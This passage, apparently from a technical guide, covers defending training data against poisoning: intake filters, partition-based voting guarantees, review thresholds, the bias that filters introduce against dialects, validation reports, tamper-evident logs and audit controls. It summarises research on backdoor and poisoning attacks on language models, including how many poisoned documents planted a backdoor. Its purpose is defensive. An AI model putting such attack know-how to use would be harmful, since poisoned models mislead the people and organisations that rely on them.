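Researchers designed all these attacks, usually with detailed knowledge of the target or the data. Real attacks may often be cruder, though there is little public evidence either way. Filters have stopped crude attacks in experiments. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past their five filters. Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter caught every poisoned record, with no false alarms, in a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick".

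Screening also makes an attack harder. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that hiding a poisoned record weakens its effect, so the attacker needs more poisoned records. An attacker who needs ten times as many may have to use more accounts or control a larger part of a supplier's output, which gives the organisation more chances to notice something suspicious in the provenance record. The extra effort is small if the attacker already controls the whole supply.

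Engineers can also accept that some poisoned data will get through and limit its effect. In deep partition aggregation (DPA), they use a fixed rule, such as a hash of each record, to divide the dataset into separate groups. They train one model on each group and let the models vote on every prediction. An added record enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose the winning label has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. In the worst case, *m* poisoned records move *m* votes from the winner to the runner-up, leaving *a* − *m* against *b* + *m*. The winner is therefore safe as long as:

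*m* < (*a* − *b*)/2

This guarantee holds no matter how ordinary the poisoned records look. An altered record can count as two, because its new hash may move it to another group. The guarantee fails if all the models start from the same poisoned base model.

When all five models agree, two added records cannot change the prediction. Yang and colleagues tested DPA with five groups as one of six defences, but they added 100 poisoned files per target, far more than the guarantee covers. Attack success fell only from 92% to 86%.

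Protection against 250 added records would require at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting a million records among them would leave each model with about 2,000. Models trained on so little data are usually less accurate and disagree more often, which weakens the guarantee.

If the provenance record is reliable, engineers can instead keep each supplier's data in a single group. The guarantee then holds for up to a certain number of dishonest suppliers, however many records each one poisons. With one model for each of the hospital group's four hospitals, a single dishonest hospital couldn't overturn a unanimous vote. But hospitals B, C and D supplied only 100 photographs each in the first dataset the hospital group bought, so three of the four models would have very little to learn from.

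## Setting thresholds and deciding what to remove

Most intake checks score a record, and the organisation then has to decide what to do with it. OWASP describes using two thresholds. Engineers may filter out records that deviate strongly from the rest, while moderate deviations trigger an alert for someone to investigate. They may trace the cause to an attacker or a weak point in the data pipeline. OWASP gives no threshold values and advises finding them by experiment.

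Filtering a record out of the training data doesn't require deleting it, so strong deviations can go into quarantine too.

OWASP also warns that ordinary quality checks are not enough for AI systems, because someone may have altered the data deliberately. Range rules catch typing errors and careless attackers, but an attacker can give a planted record plausible values.

### Choosing the two thresholds

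Suppose the hospital group has reviewed enough lesion photographs to know what share of them, *p*, turn out to be bad at each anomaly score. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing a photograph, *b* the damage if a bad one gets through, and *s* the loss if the group throws away a sound one. If reviewers never make mistakes, the cheapest policy is to:

- accept the photograph if *p* < *r*/*b*;
- remove it without review if *p* > 1 − *r*/*s*;
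- review it otherwise.

With *r* = 1, *b* = 1,000 and *s* = 20, the group should accept photographs that have less than a 0.1% chance of being bad, remove those above 95%, and review everything in between. Losing a photograph of a melanoma in a young patient might be ten times as bad as losing an ordinary one. For such photographs, *s* is 200 and the upper threshold rises to 99.5%, so a person should review nearly all of them before they are removed.

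This calculation suits accidental faults better than poison. The inspectors Zeng and colleagues hired missed most images where only the picture had been altered, so reviewing such images achieves little. A single poisoned document also has no fixed harm, because its effect depends on how many others are in the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded.

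### How outlier removal can reduce diversity

*Statement 17*, part of an Australian government standard for agencies that use AI, lists both outlier detection and diversity as suitable ways to validate data. The two can conflict. Outlier detection aims to find rare records, so it tends to flag members of small groups even when nothing is wrong with them, as Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu point out in *FairOD* (2020).

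Suppose a phone company buys 100,000 transcripts of customer calls to fine-tune an assistant. Of these, 2,000 are in a regional dialect, and faulty software has garbled another 500. The company removes transcripts with high perplexity, but the language model that computes the perplexity has seen little of the dialect:

| Transcripts | Before | Removed | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language | 97,500 | 975 | 96,525 | 99% |
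| Dialect | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Garbled | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The filter caught 90% of the garbled transcripts and removed only about 2% of the data, but it removed more intact dialect transcripts than garbled ones. The dialect's share of the dataset fell from 2.0% to 1.2%.

Nobody could tell this from the filtered dataset alone, because the supplier might have collected only 1.2% to begin with. The company therefore has to count each group before and after filtering. A single diversity score isn't enough, because the effective number of language varieties among the sound transcripts falls only from 1.10 to 1.07.

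*Picket* (2020), which describes a tool for finding corrupted records in tables, compares the share of clean records that survive filtering in each group. The gap between majority and minority groups was below 0.05 for most attributes in its tests on two demographic datasets, compared with 0.39 in the phone company's data.

One remedy is to score each dialect transcript against other dialect transcripts and give the group its own threshold. *propella-1* (2026) similarly argues that a single quality threshold for web text may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. Shekhar and colleagues built a detector intended to flag the same proportion of every group.

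Flagging the same proportion of each group can protect an attacker, though. If 100 of the dialect transcripts are poisoned and the company flags 1% of each group, it flags 20 dialect transcripts and misses at least 80 poisoned ones. Separate thresholds also require group labels, which are often missing. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) could infer a region from the web address for only 26% of 30.9 billion documents.

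If the company plans to rebalance the data, it should probably filter it first. In an early test in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019), applying the fairness step before removing poisoned and duplicate data gave a less fair model than applying it last.

### What filters have removed from real datasets

Most of the evidence comes from filters that target offensive or low-quality content rather than outliers, but these filters also apply a general rule to unusual text and images.

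C4 is a large public collection of English web pages. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) audited C4, using a classifier to guess the variety of English on each page. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a random sample of the removed pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law or politics.

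Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted 447,032 documents in African American Language in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it. The list removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of C4 as a whole. Their count isn't independent confirmation, because it relies on the same classifier, which makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the dialect in at most 45% of the texts at any level of the classifier's confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names.

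Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen of them gave African American Language lower average scores than White Mainstream English, which makes its removal more likely. The C4 word list did remove many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyping, so dropping it altogether would leave those texts in the data.

The group that loses the most mentions depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that mention real people. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter that favours text resembling pages shared on Reddit removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men.

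Their figures also show why an engineer needs counts as well as shares. Women of all origins made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The word list lowered that share to 21.2%. The quality filter raised it to 24.7%, even though it deleted a third of all mentions of women.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, collected sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs had flagged 3.5% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the sample included only flagged sentences, these figures aren't removal rates for the web as a whole.

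Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an ordinary false-positive rate. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a word list also publish how often it flags each group.

Quality scores can depend on style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested the classifier used to select educational web text for FineWeb-Edu. Rewriting 100,000 documents in the style of Wikipedia raised their average score from 1.19 to 1.49, still below the usual cutoff of 3 or 4. Deas and colleagues report that African American Language makes up 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, the parent collection, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu.

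Image filters have similar effects. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that scores how attractive an image is, which developers used to choose training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, a threshold of 6 would keep 21% of the European paintings and 0.1% of the Islamic art. At 6.5, another common threshold, none of the 13,054 images of Islamic art would remain. None of the 30,011 images of Greek and Roman art would remain either, so part of the explanation may be that the program gives higher scores to flat pictures than to photographs of objects.

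Actual outlier detectors have a more mixed record. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) ran two detectors on two sets of photographs of well-known people. For each of 222 combinations of group and detector, they compared how often the detector flagged the group with how often it flagged everyone else. In over 70% of cases, the higher rate was less than 1.2 times the lower one.

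The exceptions were hard to predict. An autoencoder flagged people with beards 3.2 times as often as others in one collection, but only 1.06 times as often in the second. Another detector flagged them 1.27 times as often in the first collection. An organisation therefore can't rely on a detector's results on other data and has to measure these ratios on its own.

### Testing a check with known bad records

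OWASP suggests testing detectors on datasets known to contain poison. An engineer can do this by copying an accepted batch, adding bad records of a chosen kind, and running the check with its usual settings. The copy must stay in quarantine so nobody trains on it by accident.

If the check misses none of *n* seeded records, its true miss rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit, *u*, is the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

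(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Records seeded | Records missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

The limit applies only to the kind of record the engineer seeded. With its standard window, AutoDetect worked well on 25-pixel patches but hardly at all on 15-pixel ones, so a perfect result on 100 large patches would not have shown how well it worked on small ones.

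The formula also assumes that each seeded record is an independent trial, but a hundred copies of one bad photograph are closer to a single trial. The same problem affects methods that look for groups, such as activation clustering, because they tend to catch or miss a whole cluster. To get a limit of 3% for such a method, the engineer would need 100 runs without a miss, each with a new set of poisoned records. The results also depend on the share of records that are poisoned, as they did in Tamang's tests.

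The phone company could also test how often its filter removes good data by seeding 100 dialect transcripts that a speaker of the dialect has confirmed are sound. The filter in the example would probably remove about 40 of them, and the company would learn this before filtering the real data.

### Review capacity and unflagged records

Suppose a dermatologist has ten hours a month to check the hospital group's new photographs, which at two minutes each is enough for 300 of the 10,000. The group could set its lower threshold so that about 200 photographs exceed it in a normal month, and use the remaining time to check 100 chosen at random from the other 9,800.

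If all 100 are sound, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad photographs among the unflagged ones is again 3%, or about 290 photographs. After a year of such results, the limit falls to 0.25%, provided the rate is steady. If the dermatologist recognises only half of the bad photographs, both limits roughly double. Random sampling is therefore useful for finding common faults that the detector misses, but poor for finding rare poison. It also provides estimates of *p* at low scores, which the group needs to set the lower threshold.

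In some months, the number of flagged photographs may jump, say to 1,500. It would then be better to hold the whole batch, sort the flagged photographs by hospital and camera, and review a random 200 of them. If 190 of those show the same fault, a single problem probably explains most of the flags, and the group can fix it instead of judging each photograph separately. Raising the threshold until only 200 photographs remain flagged would clear the queue but ignore the warning that something may be wrong with the batch.

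### Limits on each source

A cap on how much any one source may contribute works even when that source's records look ordinary. The cap may need to limit the number of records as well as the percentage. A limit of 1% lets one supplier add 10,000 documents to a collection of a million, far more than the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. With a limit of 100 documents per account, an attacker would need three accounts to add 250. A percentage cap is needed against attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the data, such as the one Draganov and colleagues studied.

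Caps work only if the provenance record correctly identifies who controls each source, since one person may own many accounts or websites. Caps can also remove rare data. If 1,500 of the phone company's 2,000 dialect transcripts come from one call centre, a cap of 500 per centre would halve the dialect's total. The company could allow a higher limit for that centre and review more of its transcripts by hand.

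### After a rejection

A rejected batch stays in quarantine until someone chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Return to the supplier.** The buyer sends back the list of affected records and a description of the fault, and asks for a corrected delivery. If it suspects poisoning, it should keep its own copy as evidence and avoid disclosing exact scores and thresholds, which would help a dishonest supplier to adjust the next delivery.
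- **Repair.** If hospital B has recorded diameters in centimetres, an engineer can multiply them by ten. The result is a new version of the dataset with a new hash, so it has to go through the intake checks again. Deleting only the flagged records is not an adequate repair for suspected poison, because the detector may have missed others from the same source.
- **Rollback.** If the bad data has already entered the training store, engineers restore the last approved version. OWASP lists versioning and rollback among the standard quality controls. Restoring the data doesn't change a model that has already trained on the bad version, so the organisation may have to retrain that model or return to an earlier one.
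- **Approved exception.** The organisation uses the data despite the failed check, for a stated purpose and a limited time. For example, it might accept a dataset with too few dialect speakers for an internal trial but not for a public product.

Who can overrule a check should depend on why it flagged the data. A dermatologist can confirm that a strange-looking lesion is real, and a speaker of a dialect can confirm that a transcript isn't garbled. Neither can rule out poisoning, so a suspicious pattern across many records from one source also needs a decision from someone responsible for security. Some judgements need several people. The three native speakers who assessed texts for Deas and colleagues hardly agreed on which ones were stereotyping.

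Neither a manager who needs the data urgently nor the engineer who built the check should be able to approve an exception alone. OWASP recommends separate author, review and deploy roles for the material that shapes the behaviour of AI agents, including datasets of human feedback. The same separation makes sense for training data in general. Teams should also be able to reject a batch that has passed every check, for instance after learning that someone has broken into the supplier's systems.

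A hash mismatch calls for a different rule. The organisation should either download the originals again or treat the changed files as new data, with their own provenance record and checks, even if a reviewer thinks the files look fine.

The person who approves an exception should sign the decision and give a reason, so that others can examine it later. If reviewers release almost everything a check flags, the threshold may be too low, or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. Adding a few known bad records to the review queue without telling the reviewers can help show which is happening.

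## What a validation report records

A validation report should let a third party with access to the data repeat every check and get the same result. An entry such as "outlier check passed" should therefore include the detector, its settings, its threshold and the data it used for comparison, because the result depends on all of them.

### A fictional report

The following report is fictional. It covers the photographs that the hospital group received in September 2026.

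| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Lesion photographs, September 2026 |
| Version as delivered | 1.0.0, 10,000 records, manifest hash 4be1…90c7 |
| Version approved | 1.1.0, 9,991 records, manifest hash d27a…13fe |
| Sources on delivery | Hospital A 4,200, B 2,900, C 1,900, D 1,000 |
| Licence | Data-sharing agreement 12, which permits model training |
| Check code | Commit 8c1f2e0, software image 55d0…a3b8, settings file 19ee…4c02 |
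| Embedding model | derm-embed 2.3, weights hash e07b…661d |
| Random seeds | 1 to 5, all reported |
| Reference set | 10,000 photographs accepted from January to June, manifest hash 90af…7712 |
| Thresholds | Plan signed on 28 August, log entry 1201 |
| Repair | Hospital B sent diameters in centimetres; converted to millimetres |
| Records removed | 9 of 212 flagged, listed in a restricted file, hash 3c58…be21 |
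| Exception | Skin tone missing too often; research use only, until 31 March 2027 |
| Decision | Accepted on 9 September by reviewer 417; exception approved by manager 088 |
| Models trained later | See log entries that cite this report |

| Check | Limit | Version 1.0.0 | Version 1.1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter missing | 2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Distance from target mix of hospitals | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
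| KS statistic for diameter | 0.019 | **0.29** | 0.011 |
| Photographs with an average outlier score above 0.65 | 300 | 212 | 203 |
| Skin tone missing | 20% | **31%** | **31%** |

Bold figures indicate failures. The report keeps the results for version 1.0.0 because a reader who saw only the second column of results wouldn't know that hospital B had changed its units, or that an engineer had edited 2,900 records to correct them.

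A version number alone doesn't identify the data. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines a widely used format for describing datasets, recommends that a dataset with regular updates keep the same version number when only new data arrives. Two organisations could therefore train on "version 1.0.0" and use different records. An engineer approving such a dataset has to save a fixed copy and hash it.

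The settings file records details such as the diversity formula the engineers used. The software image preserves an unchanged copy of the programs and libraries, because a new toolkit release may have different defaults.

A validation report needs to record random seeds because some checks, such as activation clustering in Tamang's tests, can give different results from run to run. If a bad batch fails a check in 80% of runs, an engineer who tries five seeds and reports only the most favourable result has a 67% chance of getting a pass to report. The plan should therefore fix the seeds as well as the thresholds, and the report should include every run. Even with the same seed, different graphics processors can add numbers in a different order and produce slightly different scores, so it helps to state how much variation is acceptable.

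### Making later changes visible

Anyone who can edit the report could change a threshold or delete a failure. Three tools, used together, make such changes detectable:

1. **Hash manifest.** A program computes the SHA-256 hash of every file, including the table of labels, and writes the results in a fixed order. It then hashes this list, called the manifest. If someone changes a single diagnosis, the hash of the label table changes, so the manifest changes, and so does the manifest's own hash.
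2. **Digital signature.** The reviewer uses a private key to sign the report, which contains the manifest hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this report.
3. **Append-only log.** The system adds an entry for each plan, delivery, result, decision and training run. Every entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

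*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of data before hashing them.

If an engineer later changes the diameter limit in entry 1201 from 0.019 to 0.30, so that version 1.0.0 seems to have passed, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value used in entry 1202. But an engineer who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, and the altered log will look consistent.

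To prevent this, the hospital group needs to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. If the auditor received *h*₁₂₁₀ on 2 September, the recalculated log will have a different value for that entry. An engineer could still rewrite entries made since the group last sent a hash, so sending one daily leaves at most about a day of entries unprotected.

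Signatures add evidence about who made a change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that the person who revises a dataset should sign the revision, using a signature method that quantum computers aren't expected to break. They also recommend storing permanently cropped or resized images as new entries and documenting the changes. A valid signature doesn't show whether the key was stolen, so a record of withdrawn keys is also needed.

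### Three audit questions

The fictional log contains these entries:

| Entry | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1201 | 28 August | Engineers sign the plan with checks, seeds and limits |
| 1207 | 1 September | Version 1.0.0 arrives |
| 1208 | 1 September | Results for version 1.0.0 |
| 1219 | 8 September | Engineers create version 1.1.0 |
| 1220 | 8 September | Results for version 1.1.0 |
| 1224 | 9 September | Reviewer accepts version 1.1.0 |
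| 1260 | 20 September | Training run for the model lesion-net 8 |
| 1302 | 4 October | Fine-tuning of lesion-net 8 into lesion-net 8 mobile |

To check whether the model was trained on this data, the auditor recalculates the manifest hash from the stored copy of version 1.1.0 and compares it with the hash in the report and the hash that the training program wrote in entry 1260 when it opened the data. If all three match, the program opened the approved files.

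The training program may not have used all of the photographs, and it may have used others. Entry 1260 therefore needs to list every dataset the program opened, the version of the training code, and a hash of the finished model. The code shows whether the program skipped some photographs or gave them extra weight. The auditor still has to trust the system that wrote the entry, unless they repeat the training. Repeating it is expensive and may not produce an identical model.

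**Did anyone change the threshold after seeing the result?** The diameter limit is 0.019 in both entry 1201 and the report, and the engineers signed the plan four days before the data arrived. If they had signed the plan on 2 September, they could have tried several limits first and logged only the one they liked. Even the earlier date is weak evidence if hospital B had informally sent the engineers an advance copy. One precaution is to let only an automated service open newly delivered data and have it log every run.

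The limit for missing skin-tone data stayed at 20%, so the check failed and a manager approved a restricted use of the data. If the engineers had raised the limit to 35%, the report would have recorded a pass and nobody would have had to justify it.

**Which models are affected if a source proves bad?** Suppose the hospital group discovers in November that someone at hospital C has been altering photographs since August. The auditor looks for every dataset version that contains hospital C's photographs from that period, then for every training run that opened one of those versions, and finds lesion-net 8. The auditor also has to look for models built from lesion-net 8. Lesion-net 8 mobile is therefore affected too, even though its own fine-tuning data came only from hospital A.

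The hospital group should also look for models trained on labels or text that an affected model produced, since a model's traits can pass to another model through data that looks clean. If the October batch was compared with a reference set that included the September photographs, engineers also need to rebuild that set and repeat the October checks.

The same search can show that an exception was misused. If doctors use lesion-net 8 mobile with patients, the hospital group has gone beyond the research purpose the manager approved.

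The signed report can't list models trained after the reviewer signs it, so each training run adds a log entry that cites the report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) similarly call for traceability between model versions, training data and deployed systems.

### What a perfect log can't prove

An unaltered log shows what result a check produced, but the check itself may have been poor. For example, a signed report that AutoDetect found no patches would offer little protection against the small patches it tends to miss. Attaching results from a test on data seeded with bad records would give the reader some idea of what the check can find.

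The first entry in the log may also be false. If hospital C states that all its photographs came from its own clinic, the log preserves that statement even if it is false. Content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a media file, have the same problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise using them to track a file's origin and edits, but note that they can't establish whether the content is true.

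Nor can a log reveal changes that someone made to the photographs before anyone hashed them.

### Existing formats

No widely used format for describing datasets covers everything in the fictional report. Most such formats were designed to help people find, understand or legally use data, and few have dedicated fields for a check, its threshold and its outcome.

Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first proposed in 2018, are lists of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and how they will maintain it. Creators are supposed to read the questions about cleaning before they start cleaning and answer them afterwards. A datasheet can describe a failed check well, but a program can't easily compare prose answers across hundreds of datasheets.

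Croissant is a machine-readable format. Version 1.1, from January 2026, can record the origin of a whole dataset, a file, a field or a single value, using the standard vocabulary PROV-O. It can also attach statistics to a field, such as the mean age. An engineer could add check results in the same way, but other people's software may not be able to interpret them.

Croissant requires a licence but only recommends a version number and file hashes. Software should also check that the hashes have the right format. In the specification's opening example, two values labelled "sha256" have 32 hexadecimal characters, but a SHA-256 hash has 64. The shorter length matches MD5, an older type of hash that is no longer secure.

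SPDX is a format for bills of materials, which list the components of a software product. Version 3.0 added a profile for datasets, and ISO (2026) has published it as a draft international standard. The profile requires the dataset's originator, release time and download location, but hashes and version numbers are optional. Noise, known bias and preprocessing each have a free-text field. SPDX's profile for AI models has fields for a metric and its decision threshold, but the dataset profile has no equivalent.

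SPDX's *Dataset* also requires two licence entries for every dataset, one for the licence its supplier declares and one for the licence the SPDX file's author concludes is correct. Recording both could help to expose errors, but either entry can be "no assertion", even if the file's author made no attempt to find out.

The first release candidate for SPDX 3.1 came out in January 2026, and SPDX (2026) warned that some features might still change. The candidate updates the dataset profile, and Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists better provenance information among the goals. A second candidate was planned, and SPDX had not announced a final version in its news posts up to early September.

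CycloneDX, another format for bills of materials, can list a dataset as a component of type "data", with hashes and licences. Version 1.6, released in 2024, added a declarations section where an organisation can make a claim, attach evidence and counter-evidence, and name the assessor. This section is the closest match for an intake check among these formats, though its main purpose is to show compliance with standards. The organisation would have to decide how to record thresholds and seeds.

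The Data Provenance Standards come from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. Version 1.0.0, from 2024, sorts its fields into source, provenance and use. The fields cover details including who issued the data, how and when it was generated, where it may be processed, and whether consent documents exist. They don't cover the results of intake checks.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials. Ten of them concern datasets, including a hash, provenance, licence and statistical properties such as the mean and variance. The list includes a model's version and hash algorithm but has no separate elements for a dataset's. Elements for the bill's author, signature and software version let a reader tell who produced the document and with what tool.

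| Format | Version and hash of data | Origin and licence | Place for check results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | If the creators mention them | Prose | Prose |
| Croissant 1.1 | Recommended | Licence required, detailed origin optional | Custom annotations |
| SPDX 3.0 | Optional | Originator and two licence entries required | Free text or a linked report |
| CycloneDX 1.6 and later | Optional | Optional | Claims with evidence |
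| Data Provenance Standards 1.0.0 | Dates and identifiers | Detailed fields | None |
| G7 list | Hash only | Both included | None, apart from statistics |

A practical solution is to keep the validation report as a separate signed file and record its address and hash in whichever format the organisation already uses. This avoids putting thresholds and failures in fields meant for other information.

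### How complete documentation is in practice

Even the fields that exist are often empty or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. The group found licence omission rates of over 70% and error rates of over 50% on popular hosting sites.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, a follow-up presented in 2025, examined nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used text, speech and video datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A developer who read only a dataset's own licence could therefore miss restrictions on the material inside it. A provenance record needs the licence of each source as well as the dataset's own.

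Popular datasets tend to have more complete documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section the site's template suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for use, which includes biases and limitations, had the least text. These figures don't measure whether the text was accurate.

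The number of datasets that use a format is also a poor measure of how complete their records are. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, but hosting sites can generate basic Croissant files from existing descriptions, so this figure doesn't show how many datasets have a useful provenance record. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) says that many AI bills of materials are incomplete or inaccurate, but gives no figures.

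Some publishers now check dataset metadata for missing fields. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a tool that prompts authors before submission to complete their dataset's metadata, including the conditions under which they expect the dataset to fail. Such a tool can detect empty fields, but it can't verify that the answers are honest.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

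If a patient withdraws consent and the hospital group has to delete their photograph, a third party can no longer repeat the checks on exactly the same data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend append-only databases where feasible and acknowledge that organisations may need to delete old material, but they don't explain how to reconcile the two.

One solution is to keep personal data out of the log. Photographs, patient details and scores for individual records go in storage that allows deletion, while the log holds only hashes, overall results and decisions. The two can then have different retention periods, within legal limits.

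Hashes can still reveal personal information. Anyone who has a copy of the deleted photograph can hash it, find the same value in the manifest and learn that the patient was in a skin-cancer dataset. Hashes of short values, such as dates of birth, are even less private, because a century contains only about 36,500 dates and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second.

To prevent this, the program can generate a long random number, *r*, for each record *x* and put *H*(*r* ‖ *x*) in the manifest. It stores *r* with the photograph and, when the photograph has to be deleted, deletes both. The value in the manifest stays the same, so the manifest hash still matches and the auditor can verify all the other records. But without *r*, nobody can use the remaining value to test whether a particular photograph was in the dataset. The photograph and *r* must also be unrecoverable from backups.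 If the hospital group encrypts each photograph and its random number with a key unique to that record, it can do this by destroying every copy of the key.

An auditor can still check whether the recorded results are plausible. Removing *k* of *n* records changes the distribution of any field by at most *k*/*n*, by the same reasoning that limits the effect of poisoned records. If 20 patients withdraw from version 1.1.0, the KS statistic for diameter can change by at most 0.002. The report gives 0.011, so a repeated test should give a value between 0.009 and 0.013, and the auditor should investigate a result outside that range, such as 0.018.

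This doesn't work for decisions about single photographs. If one of the nine removed photographs belonged to a patient who later withdrew, nobody can look at it again to check the decision. The reviewer's written reason may be all that remains, and it shouldn't contain details that identify the patient.

The log also shows that lesion-net 8 and its mobile version were trained on the deleted photographs, so the hospital group can decide whether to retrain them.

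## What auditors and regulators ask to see

An auditor who receives the hospital group's validation report will usually compare it with a published list of controls, which are safeguards an organisation is supposed to have, such as hash checks or approval steps. Some of these lists are law, some are voluntary standards, and some are advice.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix is a voluntary list from a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security. It has 18 domains, from auditing to device management. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) set out what an auditor should verify at a company that trains or fine-tunes models. Four of the controls deal with the quality and history of training data:

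| Control | Subject | Examples of what the auditor verifies |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-20 | Provenance and transparency | The company has documented the origin, type and format of every source and every change to the data |
| DSP-21 | Poisoning | The company validates its sources, removes suspicious data before training and has a plan for responding to poisoning |
| DSP-23 | Integrity | Systems log changes to datasets, and access controls prevent unauthorised ones |
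| DSP-24 | Differentiation and relevance | The company measures quality, accuracy, diversity and completeness, and experts in the field review the data for bias |

The hospital group's report would provide evidence for all four controls. Its list of sources supports DSP-20, its outlier scores support DSP-21, its manifest hashes support DSP-23, and its distance from the target mix of hospitals supports DSP-24. The auditor would still need other documents, such as a data dictionary that explains each field and proof that staff have learned to recognise poisoning.

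Anomaly monitoring appears under both DSP-21 and DSP-23, while diversity measurement appears under DSP-24, which can cause trouble if different teams handle them. Suppose the phone company's security team shows the auditor its perplexity filter as evidence for DSP-21. Another team counts the dialect transcripts on delivery, finds the expected 2.0%, and reports this under DSP-24. Both controls seem to be in order, but the company trains on the filtered data, where the dialect's share is 1.2%. The auditor should therefore ask for diversity results for the exact dataset version used in training.

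Some of the items are poorly suited to intake. DSP-21 includes encryption, which protects stored data from intruders but doesn't help if a supplier delivers data that is already poisoned. DSP-24 includes two fairness measures. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives a positive result in each group, and equalised odds compares its error rates. Both normally describe a model's predictions, so the hospital group couldn't calculate them at intake without training a trial model.

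In its companion implementation guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells companies to set baselines and thresholds for deviations, alert the data's owners, and track missing values, duplicates and the mix of labels over time. It doesn't suggest any threshold values.

Auditors also review a sample of approved exceptions to company policy, including exceptions for unvetted training data. They check that each has a justification, an approval and an expiry date. A manager approved the hospital group's exception for missing skin-tone data, and it expires on 31 March 2027, so it would probably pass if the manager also justified it.

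Sampling can easily miss a dataset that has no report. If the hospital group trained on 12 monthly batches and skipped the checks on one, an auditor who samples three batches has a 25% chance of picking that one. For models, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends first getting a complete inventory and comparing it with the logs of training jobs. Auditors can do the same for datasets by checking that every dataset a training run opened has a validation report.

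### MITRE ATLAS and Criterion 62

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the risk, published by an American non-profit research organisation. Using it is voluntary, and it doesn't include audit procedures. It separates the three kinds of evidence more clearly than the AI Controls Matrix does:

- "Maintain AI Dataset Provenance" calls for a detailed history of each dataset's source and modifications.
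- "Verify AI Artifacts" calls for checking cryptographic checksums.
- "Sanitize Training Data" calls for detecting poisoned data and removing or repairing it before training, and repeatedly for models that keep learning.

The entry on sanitising also recommends a content policy that removes explicit or offensive language. This is a separate task from detecting poisoned data, which may contain no such language.

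MITRE also gives each attack in ATLAS a maturity rating. In the July 2026 release, it rates publishing poisoned datasets as "demonstrated" and publishing poisoned models as "realized", a higher rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

The Australian standard has stronger wording. Under Criterion 62 in *Statement 17*, agencies "must" validate data to ensure it suits the AI system's purpose. The criterion lists six suitable techniques: type, format, range, completeness and diversity checks, and outlier detection. The word "must" applies to validation in general, so an agency could presumably leave out some of the six if it had good reasons.

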